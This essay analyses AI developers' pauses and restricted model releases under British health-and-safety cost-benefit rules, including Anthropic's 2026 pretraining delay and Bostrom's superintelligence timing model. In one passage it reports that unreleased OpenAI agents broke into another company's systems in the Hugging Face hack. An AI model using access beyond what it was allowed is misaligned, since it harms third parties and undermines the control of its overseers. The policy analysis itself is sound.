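Anthropic chose the restriction freely, so it doesn't show what the test would have required. The company's scaling policy didn't require it, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low.

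### Release to selected users

The activity continues under a restricted release. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic first offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is available to vetted security teams and life scientists from $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text).

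The developer gives up the customers it turns away, which HSE would probably treat like the continuing production losses from a slower machine.

HSE also accepts that a firm may need a more dangerous component because nothing else will make its essential product. Security teams are in a similar position, since a model that can't find ways to break into software is of limited use for defending it. An inspector could not sensibly ask the developer to remove that ability from a product for defenders, but could ask it to check who its customers are, because the need for the ability justifies selling the model only to defenders.

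Developers can delay a model and also restrict its release. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it planned to release the model broadly but initially limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

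### A pause with no end date

A pause with no end date can still be a safety measure if a condition would end it. Anthropic's April restriction had no end date but was to last until adequate safeguards were in place. A prohibition notice works the same way.

The missing date does make the sacrifice hard to calculate, but the developer could work out the cost and the risk reduction for three months, pause if the test required it, then repeat the calculation. The answer might change if a better safeguard appeared or if rivals released equally dangerous models. Repeating the calculation would also stop the developer from using ten years of hypothetical losses to reject a pause that might last only a few months.

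This becomes less convincing if nobody knows how to meet the condition. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, but others are not convinced. If it is not fixable, a pause "until the model is controllable" could last for ever. Lord Tucker's remark suggests that a grave enough danger could still require the developer to stop, but he was considering whether to stop work for one night shift, not indefinitely.

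### Permanent withholding

Permanently withholding one model need not end the activity. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Withholding a model like this is not a safety measure, so a developer could not claim lost sales as a cost.

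A developer that withheld a model for safety reasons would usually have others to sell. So an inspector could treat the decision as a choice between designs, and the test could require the safer one.

Withholding every future frontier model is much closer to ending the activity. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources about the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some people think the companies should stop training new ones.

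Keeping models internal would end public access to them, but the companies could still use them to build and sell products for business, science and mathematics. Whether that is a new way of doing the same work or a different business depends, again, on how broadly one describes the essence of the activity.

Giving up all public sales would also be an expensive way to remove only part of the risk, since the models could still cause harm when used internally. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If tighter controls on internal use would remove more risk for less money, a developer could have a fairly strong argument that giving up all public sales was grossly disproportionate.

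HSE's essence passage would help a developer most if the measure in question were to stop all training of new models. Even then, an inspector might deny that the business had ended, because the developer could keep selling its existing models for a while. The passage could also favour a company whose only business is frontier AI over a technology group that could stop training and rely on its other products. HSE's insistence on a level playing field is a reason to treat the group's AI division as a separate undertaking.

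If an inspector accepted that a training ban would end the undertaking, HSE's guidance would leave only the question of how to train more safely. A permanent ban would then need another basis, such as the upper limit on tolerable risk or a new Act of Parliament.

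## How much revenue a pause loses and how much it only postpones

When a pause counts as a safety measure, the developer has to work out how much it loses by pausing. Its own lost revenue counts on all three views, but a sale delayed from this year to next costs it very little. The loss from the same pause can differ by a factor of 20, depending on how much of the revenue comes back later.

### HSE's rules for lost production

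HSE takes "sacrifice" to mean a cost the firm cannot recover. If a firm stops a factory for ten days to fit a safety device, it may count only the production it loses in those ten days.

Even those ten days may not count in full, depending on what will end the plant's life. If its lease expires on a fixed date, the plant loses ten days of production. If it will run for a set number of operating hours, or until its raw material runs out, stopping now means running ten days longer at the end. HSE calls this deferred production and gives the example of oil or gas that stays in the field while engineers work on the platform. In that case, the firm may count only interest on the delayed income, its operating costs during the work, and any increase in operating costs at the end of the plant's life.

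The lost interest can still be large. Suppose the platform would have pumped £10 million of oil in those ten days, and will now sell it when the field runs dry in 15 years. At 5% a year, £10 million in 15 years is worth about £4.8 million today, so the firm loses more than half the value. If it could sell the oil next year, it would lose only about £0.5 million.

HSE's other rules mostly reduce the costs a firm can claim. The firm should use planned downtime if it can, and if it also installs a faster conveyor belt during the shutdown, it can't count the extra days that takes. It must also deduct any savings from the measure, such as lower running costs or avoided damage to its own plant.

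HSE subtracts these savings from the cost instead of counting them as a safety benefit, which matters because the disproportion factor multiplies safety benefits. With a factor of 10, preventing £1 million of damage to the firm's own building takes £1 million off the cost. Counting it as a safety benefit would instead raise the firm's spending limit by £10 million. HSE allows a possible exception for rebuilding plant that itself protects people, such as a hazardous waste treatment works, and accepts that this can bias the result in favour of safety. By analogy, an AI developer would deduct prevented damage to its ordinary servers from the cost of a pause, but might have to count prevented damage to its safety monitoring system as a safety benefit.

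### From an oil field to an AI model

A model doesn't wear out, so its sales mostly end when something better replaces it. If the developer will replace the model on a fixed date, a 42-day delay shortens its sales life by 42 days, and the revenue from those days is lost. If the replacement also slips by 42 days, the model gets its full sales life, and its revenue is mostly postponed.

Delayed model sales are less like delayed oil production than they look, though. Suppose each new model earns £3 million a day more than the one before. If the replacement slips by 42 days, the developer gets back 42 days of the first model's sales, but the replacement's extra £3 million a day also starts 42 days late. Unless the developer catches up, it passes the loss from one model to the next. An oil company doesn't have this problem, because the field eventually runs dry and its total output is the same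 with or without a delay.

A pause only postpones a sale if the customer has a fixed amount of work that can wait. A law firm that wants a model to sort through 20 years of old contracts will probably still want that in six weeks. A shop that uses a model to answer customers' questions needs it every day, and won't buy six weeks' worth of extra answers after the pause. Most developers would have both kinds of customer, so they would have to estimate the mix and also allow for customers who leave for a rival.

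The developer also keeps selling its older models during a pause. If they bring in £10 million a day and the new model would raise the total to £13 million, the pause loses £3 million a day, minus the cost of earning it. Serving a larger model can take a lot of computing power, so this deduction may be big.

The revenue lost also depends on whether the developer delays release or training. If it holds back a finished model, it starts losing sales immediately. If it delays training, it loses no sales until the date the model would have been ready, which may be many months away. Meanwhile it can use the chips for other work, and it should deduct the value of that work from the cost of the delay. Training schedules also have natural gaps, for example while a data centre installs new hardware, and HSE would expect a developer to do its safety work in those gaps if it could.

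A pause can postpone harm as well as sales. If the developer doesn't use the 42 days to make the model safer, it releases the same model with the same dangers, and most of the people who would have been harmed are still harmed, but later. Delaying the harm is worth little in the calculation. HSE discounts future safety benefits at 1.5% a year, so at £2 million per death, postponing a death by a year is worth about £30,000.

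This provides a check on a developer's claims. If the developer says its lost sales are unrecoverable because the model's replacement date is fixed, it should also count as a benefit that the public is exposed to the model for 42 fewer days. If it says the whole schedule will slide, the public is exposed for just as long, so any reduction in risk has to come from better safeguards, and the developer can't claim all its delayed sales as lost.

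### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer is considering delaying a new model by 42 days. The model would earn £3 million a day more than the developer's existing ones, after running costs, so the developer would forgo £126 million during the delay. If it recovers those sales a year later, it loses only the interest, which at 5% is £6.3 million.

The developer uses a disproportion factor of 10 and values each death avoided at £2 million, so the test requires it to spend up to £20 million to avoid each death. Dividing the sacrifice by £20 million gives the number of statistical deaths avoided at which the developer must accept the delay. The last row adds £5 billion of third-party benefits, which the regulators' rule excludes.

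| What counts as the sacrifice | Amount | Deaths the delay must prevent | Equivalent cut in the chance of an accident killing a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost for good | £126m | 6.3 | 6.3 in a million |
| Sales recovered a year later | £6.3m | 0.3 | 0.3 in a million |
| Sales lost for good, plus third-party benefits | £5,126m | 256 | 256 in a million |

The delay is required if it prevents more deaths than the third column shows. The last column gives the same thresholds for a rare catastrophe. Cutting the chance of a million deaths by 6.3 in a million prevents 6.3 deaths on average.

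These are very small changes in probability, and whether a delay could achieve them depends on how likely the model is to cause the accident. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the delay has to remove about 0.6% of that risk when the sales are lost, 0.03% when they are deferred, and 26% when the £5 billion counts. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the first two figures rise to 63% and about 3%. With the £5 billion included, the developer could refuse even a delay that removed the risk completely, because it would prevent only ten deaths on average.

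People who think a catastrophe is fairly likely, and that the delay would do much to prevent it, will therefore require the delay whichever losses count, while those who think the chance is one in a billion will let the developer refuse. Which losses count affects the answer only for people whose estimates fall in between.

Nobody can estimate the effect of a six-week delay to within a few parts in a million. HSE expects a firm that refuses a measure to test how much its answer depends on its assumptions, and several assumptions in this example affect the answer a lot.

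- **Operating costs.** If the developer expects to recover its sales but pays £0.5 million a day for chips that stand idle, it adds £21 million to the interest. The threshold rises from 0.3 deaths to about 1.4.
- **The disproportion factor.** HSE's nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 2 and sales lost for good, the threshold is 31.5 deaths instead of 6.3.
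- **Deferral of third-party benefits.** Anyone who counts other people's losses should also ask how much of them is recoverable. If users recover the whole £5 billion a year later, the interest is £250 million. Adding the developer's £6.3 million gives a threshold of about 13 deaths, not 256.

The last point weakens the economic case against short pauses, since a business that gets a better model six weeks late may lose little in the long run. It doesn't refute the medical case, because a later release can't help a patient who died during the delay.

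The interest rate matters less. At 3.5%, the lowest rate HSE accepts for future costs, the interest falls from £6.3 million to £4.4 million and the threshold drops to 0.2 deaths.

### The value of a death avoided

The £2 million per death is a round number. HSE last updated its checklist in July 2024 but kept the 2003 value from the chemical plant example. HSE doubles that value for deaths from cancer.

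UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide published by Britain's pipeline operators, gives a more recent figure. It takes the £1 million that HSE used in 2001, which came from the government's appraisal of road schemes, and raises it in line with retail prices to about £2.5 million in 2025. This is an industry estimate rather than an official value, and UKOPA tells its members to treat it as a minimum.

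It could be too low for two reasons. HSE's figure had already reached £1,336,800 by 2003, so applying the same price increases from that point would give a higher result. HSE also says the value should rise with national income per head as well as with prices, because people value safety more as they get richer.

| Value per death avoided | Deaths needed, sales lost | Deaths needed, sales deferred | Deaths needed, sales lost plus £5bn |
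|---|---|---|---|
| £1.34m (HSE, 2003 prices) | 9.4 | 0.47 | 383 |
| £2m (the example) | 6.3 | 0.32 | 256 |
| £2.5m (UKOPA, 2025 prices) | 5.0 | 0.25 | 205 |

Using the newest value of a death instead of the oldest lowers every threshold by a little under half. The choice between lost and deferred sales has a larger effect, changing the threshold twentyfold, and including the £5 billion multiplies it by about 40. A developer and a regulator who disagreed about a pause would therefore gain little by arguing over the value of a death.

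### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for pausing pretraining: it had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend the pause if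 it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this delayed some launches. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

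HSE's rules would treat these measures differently. The release pause probably has the more immediate cost, because a finished model could start earning at once. But Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had released three weeks earlier. The company could therefore count only what a newer model would have added to their earnings.

The pretraining delay does not reduce sales until the next model would have gone on sale, and Anthropic has not given that date. The launch may also slip by less than six weeks. Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale research is continuing and will "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". If that research made up two weeks, the developer in the worked example would lose 28 days of extra sales, or £84 million, instead of £126 million.

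Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in recent months. Their time is part of the sacrifice in the ordinary sense of *Edwards*. But the earlier group moved indefinitely, so Anthropic could not count all of that group's salaries as a cost of a six-week delay. A regulator would probably treat the staff moves as a separate measure with its own costs and benefits.

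One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and might be using the time for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. No public evidence settles whether the delay was real.

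The commenter's suspicion would matter under the test, but for a slightly different reason than the commenter meant. If Anthropic moved its safety work into a natural gap between training runs, it did what HSE recommends, and the low cost is no reason to criticise it. If the gap would have been just as long without the safety work, the delay itself cost nothing and removed no risk, so only the work done during it would count as a safety measure. An inspector would want to see the training schedule from before the decision.

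It is also uncertain how much risk the delay removes, since *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

### Evidence from revenue and the share price

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "at many points we have given up revenue" or a large part of Anthropic's commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes left it no choice. Neither view helps much in estimating what this delay will cost.

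Anthropic's next few sets of accounts may not help much in estimating how much revenue a pause loses or postpones. They can't include sales of a model that the company hasn't trained, and its current revenue may keep growing throughout the delay. Earlier launches would also be hard to use for an estimate, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, and it would be hard to separate the extra revenue from one model from that of the next.

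Anthropic's share price rose after Amodei published the essay, though the essay may not have caused the rise. The company had been public for less than two weeks. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, against an offer price of $83 (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

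Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether the delay cost the company money, because other events may also have affected the price. Some investors may have been pleased by the delay, since 정 reports a view in the market that stronger safety measures had made the company more trustworthy. But Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and the shares of several cybersecurity companies rose by between 8% and 12%. Alphabet, which owns Google, gained 7.4%. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. They had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

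The share price would be a poor measure of the loss from a pause even on a quiet day. 정 puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.42 trillion. The worked example's loss of £126 million is roughly a hundredth of one per cent of that. Nobody could detect it in a share that was moving by more than 10% a day.

A change in a company's value is also not the same as the cost of a safety measure. If investors had feared a six-month pause and then heard it would last six weeks, the shares might rise even though the delay lost sales. They might also rise because investors thought the delay made an expensive accident or a government ban less likely. HSE would let Anthropic deduct some of that gain from the cost of the delay, such as avoided damage to its own systems, but it does not require a firm to consider how an accident would affect its share price.

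To get a usable figure, a regulator would need Anthropic's internal documents, such as its sales forecasts and release schedules from before and after the decision. The difference between the two forecasts, minus recovered sales and savings, would be the company's own estimate of its sacrifice. Anthropic would have to produce these documents because it would carry the burden of proof.

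## Whether delayed medical and scientific benefits count as risks created by delay

British regulators would not let an AI developer count patients' losses from a pause as a cost, because those losses fall on people other than the developer. But regulators do count danger to other people as a risk, so a developer could argue that a pause would lead to the deaths of patients whom an earlier treatment would have saved, and that those deaths should count as risks under the test.

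### HSE's rule for transferred risk

A safety measure can protect one group by endangering another. HSE treats these cases differently depending on whether the new danger comes from the same hazard as the old one.

HSE's example of the same hazard is a ventilation system that pumps workplace fumes outside, which reduces the workers' exposure but increases the public's. HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to the workers, and the firm compares the remaining benefit with the cost of the system.

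HSE's example of a different hazard is a scaffold fan, a platform that sticks out from scaffolding and catches falling objects before they hit people below. The scaffolders who fit it might fall. HSE treats their safety separately. The firm must fit the fans if the danger to the public requires them, and must also make the fitting as safe as is reasonably practicable. But the firm should not fit them if, with both risks properly controlled, fitting them would still be more dangerous than leaving them off.

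A model that helps somebody build a weapon is a different hazard from an untreated cancer, so the scaffolding rule would apply. It would require the developer to reduce the delay's harm to patients as far as is reasonably practicable, and would rule out the delay if it still killed more people than it saved.

The duty to limit the harm could work against a developer that wants to release its model to everyone. If a pause is harmful because it keeps the model from cancer researchers, the developer can give them access and still withhold the model from the public.

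### Whether the delay causes the deaths

The rule applies only if the delay transfers a risk to patients. In both of HSE's examples, the safety measure exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. The scaffolder, for example, is safe on the ground until the firm sends him up. A cancer patient, however, would be just as ill if the developer had never existed.

The developer could correctly reply that the patient is worse off than if the model were released today, which is the comparison used for lost revenue. But that loss doesn't make the disease a danger arising from the developer's business, which is what section 3 of the 1974 Act covers.

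HSE's guidance on control gives slightly more support to the developer's argument that delayed benefits count. A firm has to consider only risks that it can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, through the way it runs its undertaking. HSE includes risks from external events in the second category. A disease is an external event, and a good enough model might mitigate its consequences.

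HSE was presumably thinking of events that make a firm's own site dangerous, such as an earthquake, which it mentions in a footnote. If untreated disease were a risk of the developer's undertaking, the Act would also require the developer to reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The developer might have to give its model to hospitals for free, and move engineers from advertising tools to medical ones, until the sacrifice became grossly disproportionate to the lives saved. Developers are unlikely to argue for that duty, but it is hard to see how they could rely on this reading without accepting the duty.

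Withdrawing a model that people already use is different from delaying a new one. If a hospital relies on a model to check prescriptions and the developer switches it off overnight, the developer's decision creates a danger that patients did not face the day before.

The nearest case in existing guidance is probably the closure of a level crossing. ORR wants railways to consider closure first, but says the decision requires careful thought about alternative routes and "the potential transfer of risk". People who used the crossing still need a way across. ORR adds that others are best placed to make these judgements.

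A developer therefore has a better argument against recalling a model than against delaying one. Anthropic could have made that argument in June, when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, if any hospital depended on them. Even then, the scaffolding rule might require only a few days' notice so that the hospital could switch to another model.

### Risk across a whole system

Perhaps patients' deaths fall outside the developer's duty only because the law divides responsibility for safety between firms. Fingleton criticises this division in the nuclear sector, where each duty holder has to reduce only the risks from hazards it controls. In his example, a dockyard's delay in making safety improvements could affect the safety of operations at sea, but no single body has a duty to keep the total risk as low as reasonably practicable.

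Fingleton's Recommendation 9 would give that job to a "controlling mind" by December 2027. The Ministry of Defence would take this role for warheads and submarines, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority would take it for decommissioning. Each would weigh risks across its whole sector and direct the duty holders, who would keep their own legal duties.

Railways face a similar problem with connected risks. According to RSSB's *Are we reasonable about reasonable practicability*, published in July 2026, the law does not require employers to minimise each risk separately. Employers must instead consider whether a control is reasonably practicable "given its effects on one or more risks". A developer could quote this to support counting disease as a risk of delay, but RSSB is discussing the risks of running a railway, for which someone is already responsible.

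The Ministry of Defence can weigh dockyard risks against submarine risks because it is responsible for both. In Britain, only the government as a whole is responsible for both the misuse of AI and untreated cancer. A developer would make a poor controlling mind because it controls only access to its own model. Fingleton's point supports having ministers compare the two risks, as they would under a separate public decision about benefits, but it doesn't give the developer authority to do so.

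### When one life counts as ten

Suppose a regulator nevertheless accepted that a delay kills patients. The result would depend on where it put those deaths in the calculation.

In the example below, a pause costs the developer £50 million, prevents 10 deaths from misuse of a model, and causes 40 deaths among patients. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer has to spend up to £200 million to prevent the 10 deaths.

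| What the regulator does with the 40 deaths | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | £50m is below the £200m limit | Pause required |
| Adds them to the sacrifice | £50m + £80m = £130m, still below £200m | Pause required |
| Subtracts them from the benefit, as with the fumes | 10 − 40 = −30 lives saved | No pause |
| Compares the two risks, as with the scaffolding | 40 deaths exceed 10 | No pause |

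The second row is strange because the regulator has counted all 40 patients and still requires a pause that leaves 30 more people dead. The factor multiplies the lives the pause saves but not the lives lost because of it, so one person killed by the model counts as much as ten patients who die because of the pause. If the £5 billion of third-party benefits in the earlier worked example consisted entirely of patients' lives, it would represent 2,500 deaths, yet the test would require any delay that prevented more than 256 deaths.

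Reformers who want to count society's losses from delay will find it harder to justify keeping a factor of 10. A wide margin makes sense when there is money on one side and lives on the other. HSE also defends it as partial compensation for imprecise estimates, because mistakes about serious risks can kill people. But when there are lives on both sides, a mistake in either direction can kill people, so imprecision is no longer a reason to favour the pause.

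Recommendation 8 would avoid the problem by abolishing gross disproportion, but it would also remove the margin for monetary costs. A narrower solution is to keep the disproportion factor for monetary costs and compare lives one for one, as HSE already does for scaffolders.

Some people would still give more weight to the model's victims because they think killing a bystander is worse than failing to cure a patient. That is a respectable view, but HSE's inspectors did not choose the factor of 10 to measure that difference. Anyone who thinks killing is ten times worse also has a good reason to leave the patients out of the developer's calculation altogether.

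### Bostrom's calculation of the cost of waiting

The most ambitious case for counting deaths from delay concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He argues that if a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, building it is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

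His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when:

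(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people propose never launching, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

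*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ after it (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but they lose a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has an 80% chance. The expected loss is therefore also about 2 points. Because the gain and the loss are so close, the best wait is only eight months.

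The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give results for many other combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast progress on safety shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress can also shorten it because waiting achieves little. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens it. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

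Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once the advanced system exists, because researchers can test it, and then slows down as they run out of easy problems. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for a few months or years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument therefore gives more support to delaying the release of a finished model than to delaying its training. If Anthropic's models are close enough to superintelligence for the argument to apply, it would support the company's November pause on releases more than its delay to pretraining that month.

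Bostrom's formula assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which makes short waits look more harmful than they are. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. If the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is best under the formula when the risk is below about 19%. At the present death rate, a short wait would be worthwhile at any risk above about 6%.

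### What the calculation implies for a six-week pause

If a six-week pause postponed superintelligence by the full six weeks, and superintelligence would have ended nearly all deaths at once, about 7 million people would die because of the pause. Human extinction would kill 8 billion. On a simple count of deaths, the pause would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points.

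The pause might also postpone superintelligence by much less than six weeks. If it delayed the benefits by only the two or three days that Lifland estimated for dangerous capabilities, the loss would be between 340,000 and 510,000 lives, and the necessary reduction in risk would be proportionally smaller.

A developer could not use either figure for an ordinary frontier model, because such a model doesn't end disease. Bostrom doubts that even systems just short of human-level general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly. New treatments must go through long clinical trials, and then need more time to reach enough people to affect global death rates. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could become a permanent ban.

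A more basic problem with using the calculation in safety law is that it can approve a launch that kills most people if the survivors gain enough years. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. If 100 people have 40 years left each, they have 4,000 years in total. A launch that was certain to kill 97 of them but gave the other three 1,400 years each would raise the total to 4,200 years, so the simplest model would approve it. HSE's upper limit on risk is meant to prevent such trades.

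Online readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly criticized its premises. Several objected that it considers only people alive today. Bostrom replied that he was exploring one moral view, which he would not endorse all things considered but which might form part of a better one. Leaving out future generations matters less for the reasonable practicability test, since HSE's calculation for the chemical plant also counts the people an explosion would hurt but not their potential descendants.

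Another reader complained that the paper treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify longer waits. For example, he said that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch. A developer that claims its pause leads to deaths also has to account for treatments that would arrive without its model.

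### Häggström's objection to imposing the gamble

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already argued against gambles of this kind. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping the gap as a bridge opens. A sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives.

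Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-imminent decision to release GPT-5. He accepts that the model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he objects that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe, that billions of lives were at stake, and that OpenAI, unlike the taxi driver, hadn't asked permission. OpenAI released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but that doesn't refute him, because a driver who takes a 1% risk will usually get across the bridge.

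A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but does not rely on it, because he thinks it is unclear how far to trust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He puts the burden on developers to show, before release, that the risk is small, which is close to the legal position under section 40 of the 1974 Act.

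Häggström also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of advanced AI. If each new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Developers could overlook this cumulative risk when using the reasonable practicability test, because they would naturally apply it to one model at a time. HSE's guidance offers some protection, since HSE tells firms to consider the "full picture" of a risk and not just "a slice of time".

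Häggström replied to Bostrom directly in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objecting that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He does not think everyone should have a veto, because that would block almost any large project, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

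The surgery comparison is vulnerable to this objection because a patient can choose to risk her own life, whereas a developer that launches a superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

Bostrom could answer that nobody asks patients to consent to a delay either, including those who die of cancer during a six-week pause. But consent usually matters more when one person endangers another than when one person declines to help. For example, a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to refuse to operate.

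Asking for consent would not necessarily produce a longer pause. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, and some of them might vote for one. His figures and Häggström's objection could inform a public decision, but neither shows that a developer should make that decision as part of its own cost calculation.

### What a pause actually delays

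The best evidence that AI helps patients comes from a kind of system that a pause on frontier models would not affect, but people often treat AI as a single technology when they make claims about its medical benefits.

In the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, about 106,000 women had their breast scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

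The software was Transpara, a specialised image-recognition system. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it sorted the scans by risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists interpret them. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a version trained, validated and tested on more than a million mammograms, which another screening programme was using in March 2021. That was more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so delaying a frontier model would not have delayed this software.

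The trial shows what good evidence of a loss from delay would look like. An earlier analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it. At those rates, a programme that screened a million women a year and had to wait six weeks for the software would miss about 160 cancers that AI would have helped to find. Doctors would find many of them later, so this is not a count of deaths, but an inspector could check the figure and work from it.

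In mathematics, frontier models have clearly produced new knowledge, often without being released. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the manuscripts came from an unreleased model and offered solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal Anthropic model settled that problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, in December. Withholding these models from customers did not prevent the discoveries, but delaying their training would have delayed the results.

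Other results do seem to have depended on a model's release. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public. If OpenAI had held the model back, the three researchers would probably have had to wait or hope that someone at the company chose the same problem. A release pause can therefore slow science by limiting who can put problems to the model.

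There is much less evidence of this kind for medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags possible abnormalities for a doctor to check. It separately discusses open-ended diagnosis, where a general-purpose model would be more useful. No published trial appears to have measured how many patients benefit from the general release of a frontier model, or how many would suffer if the release came six weeks later.

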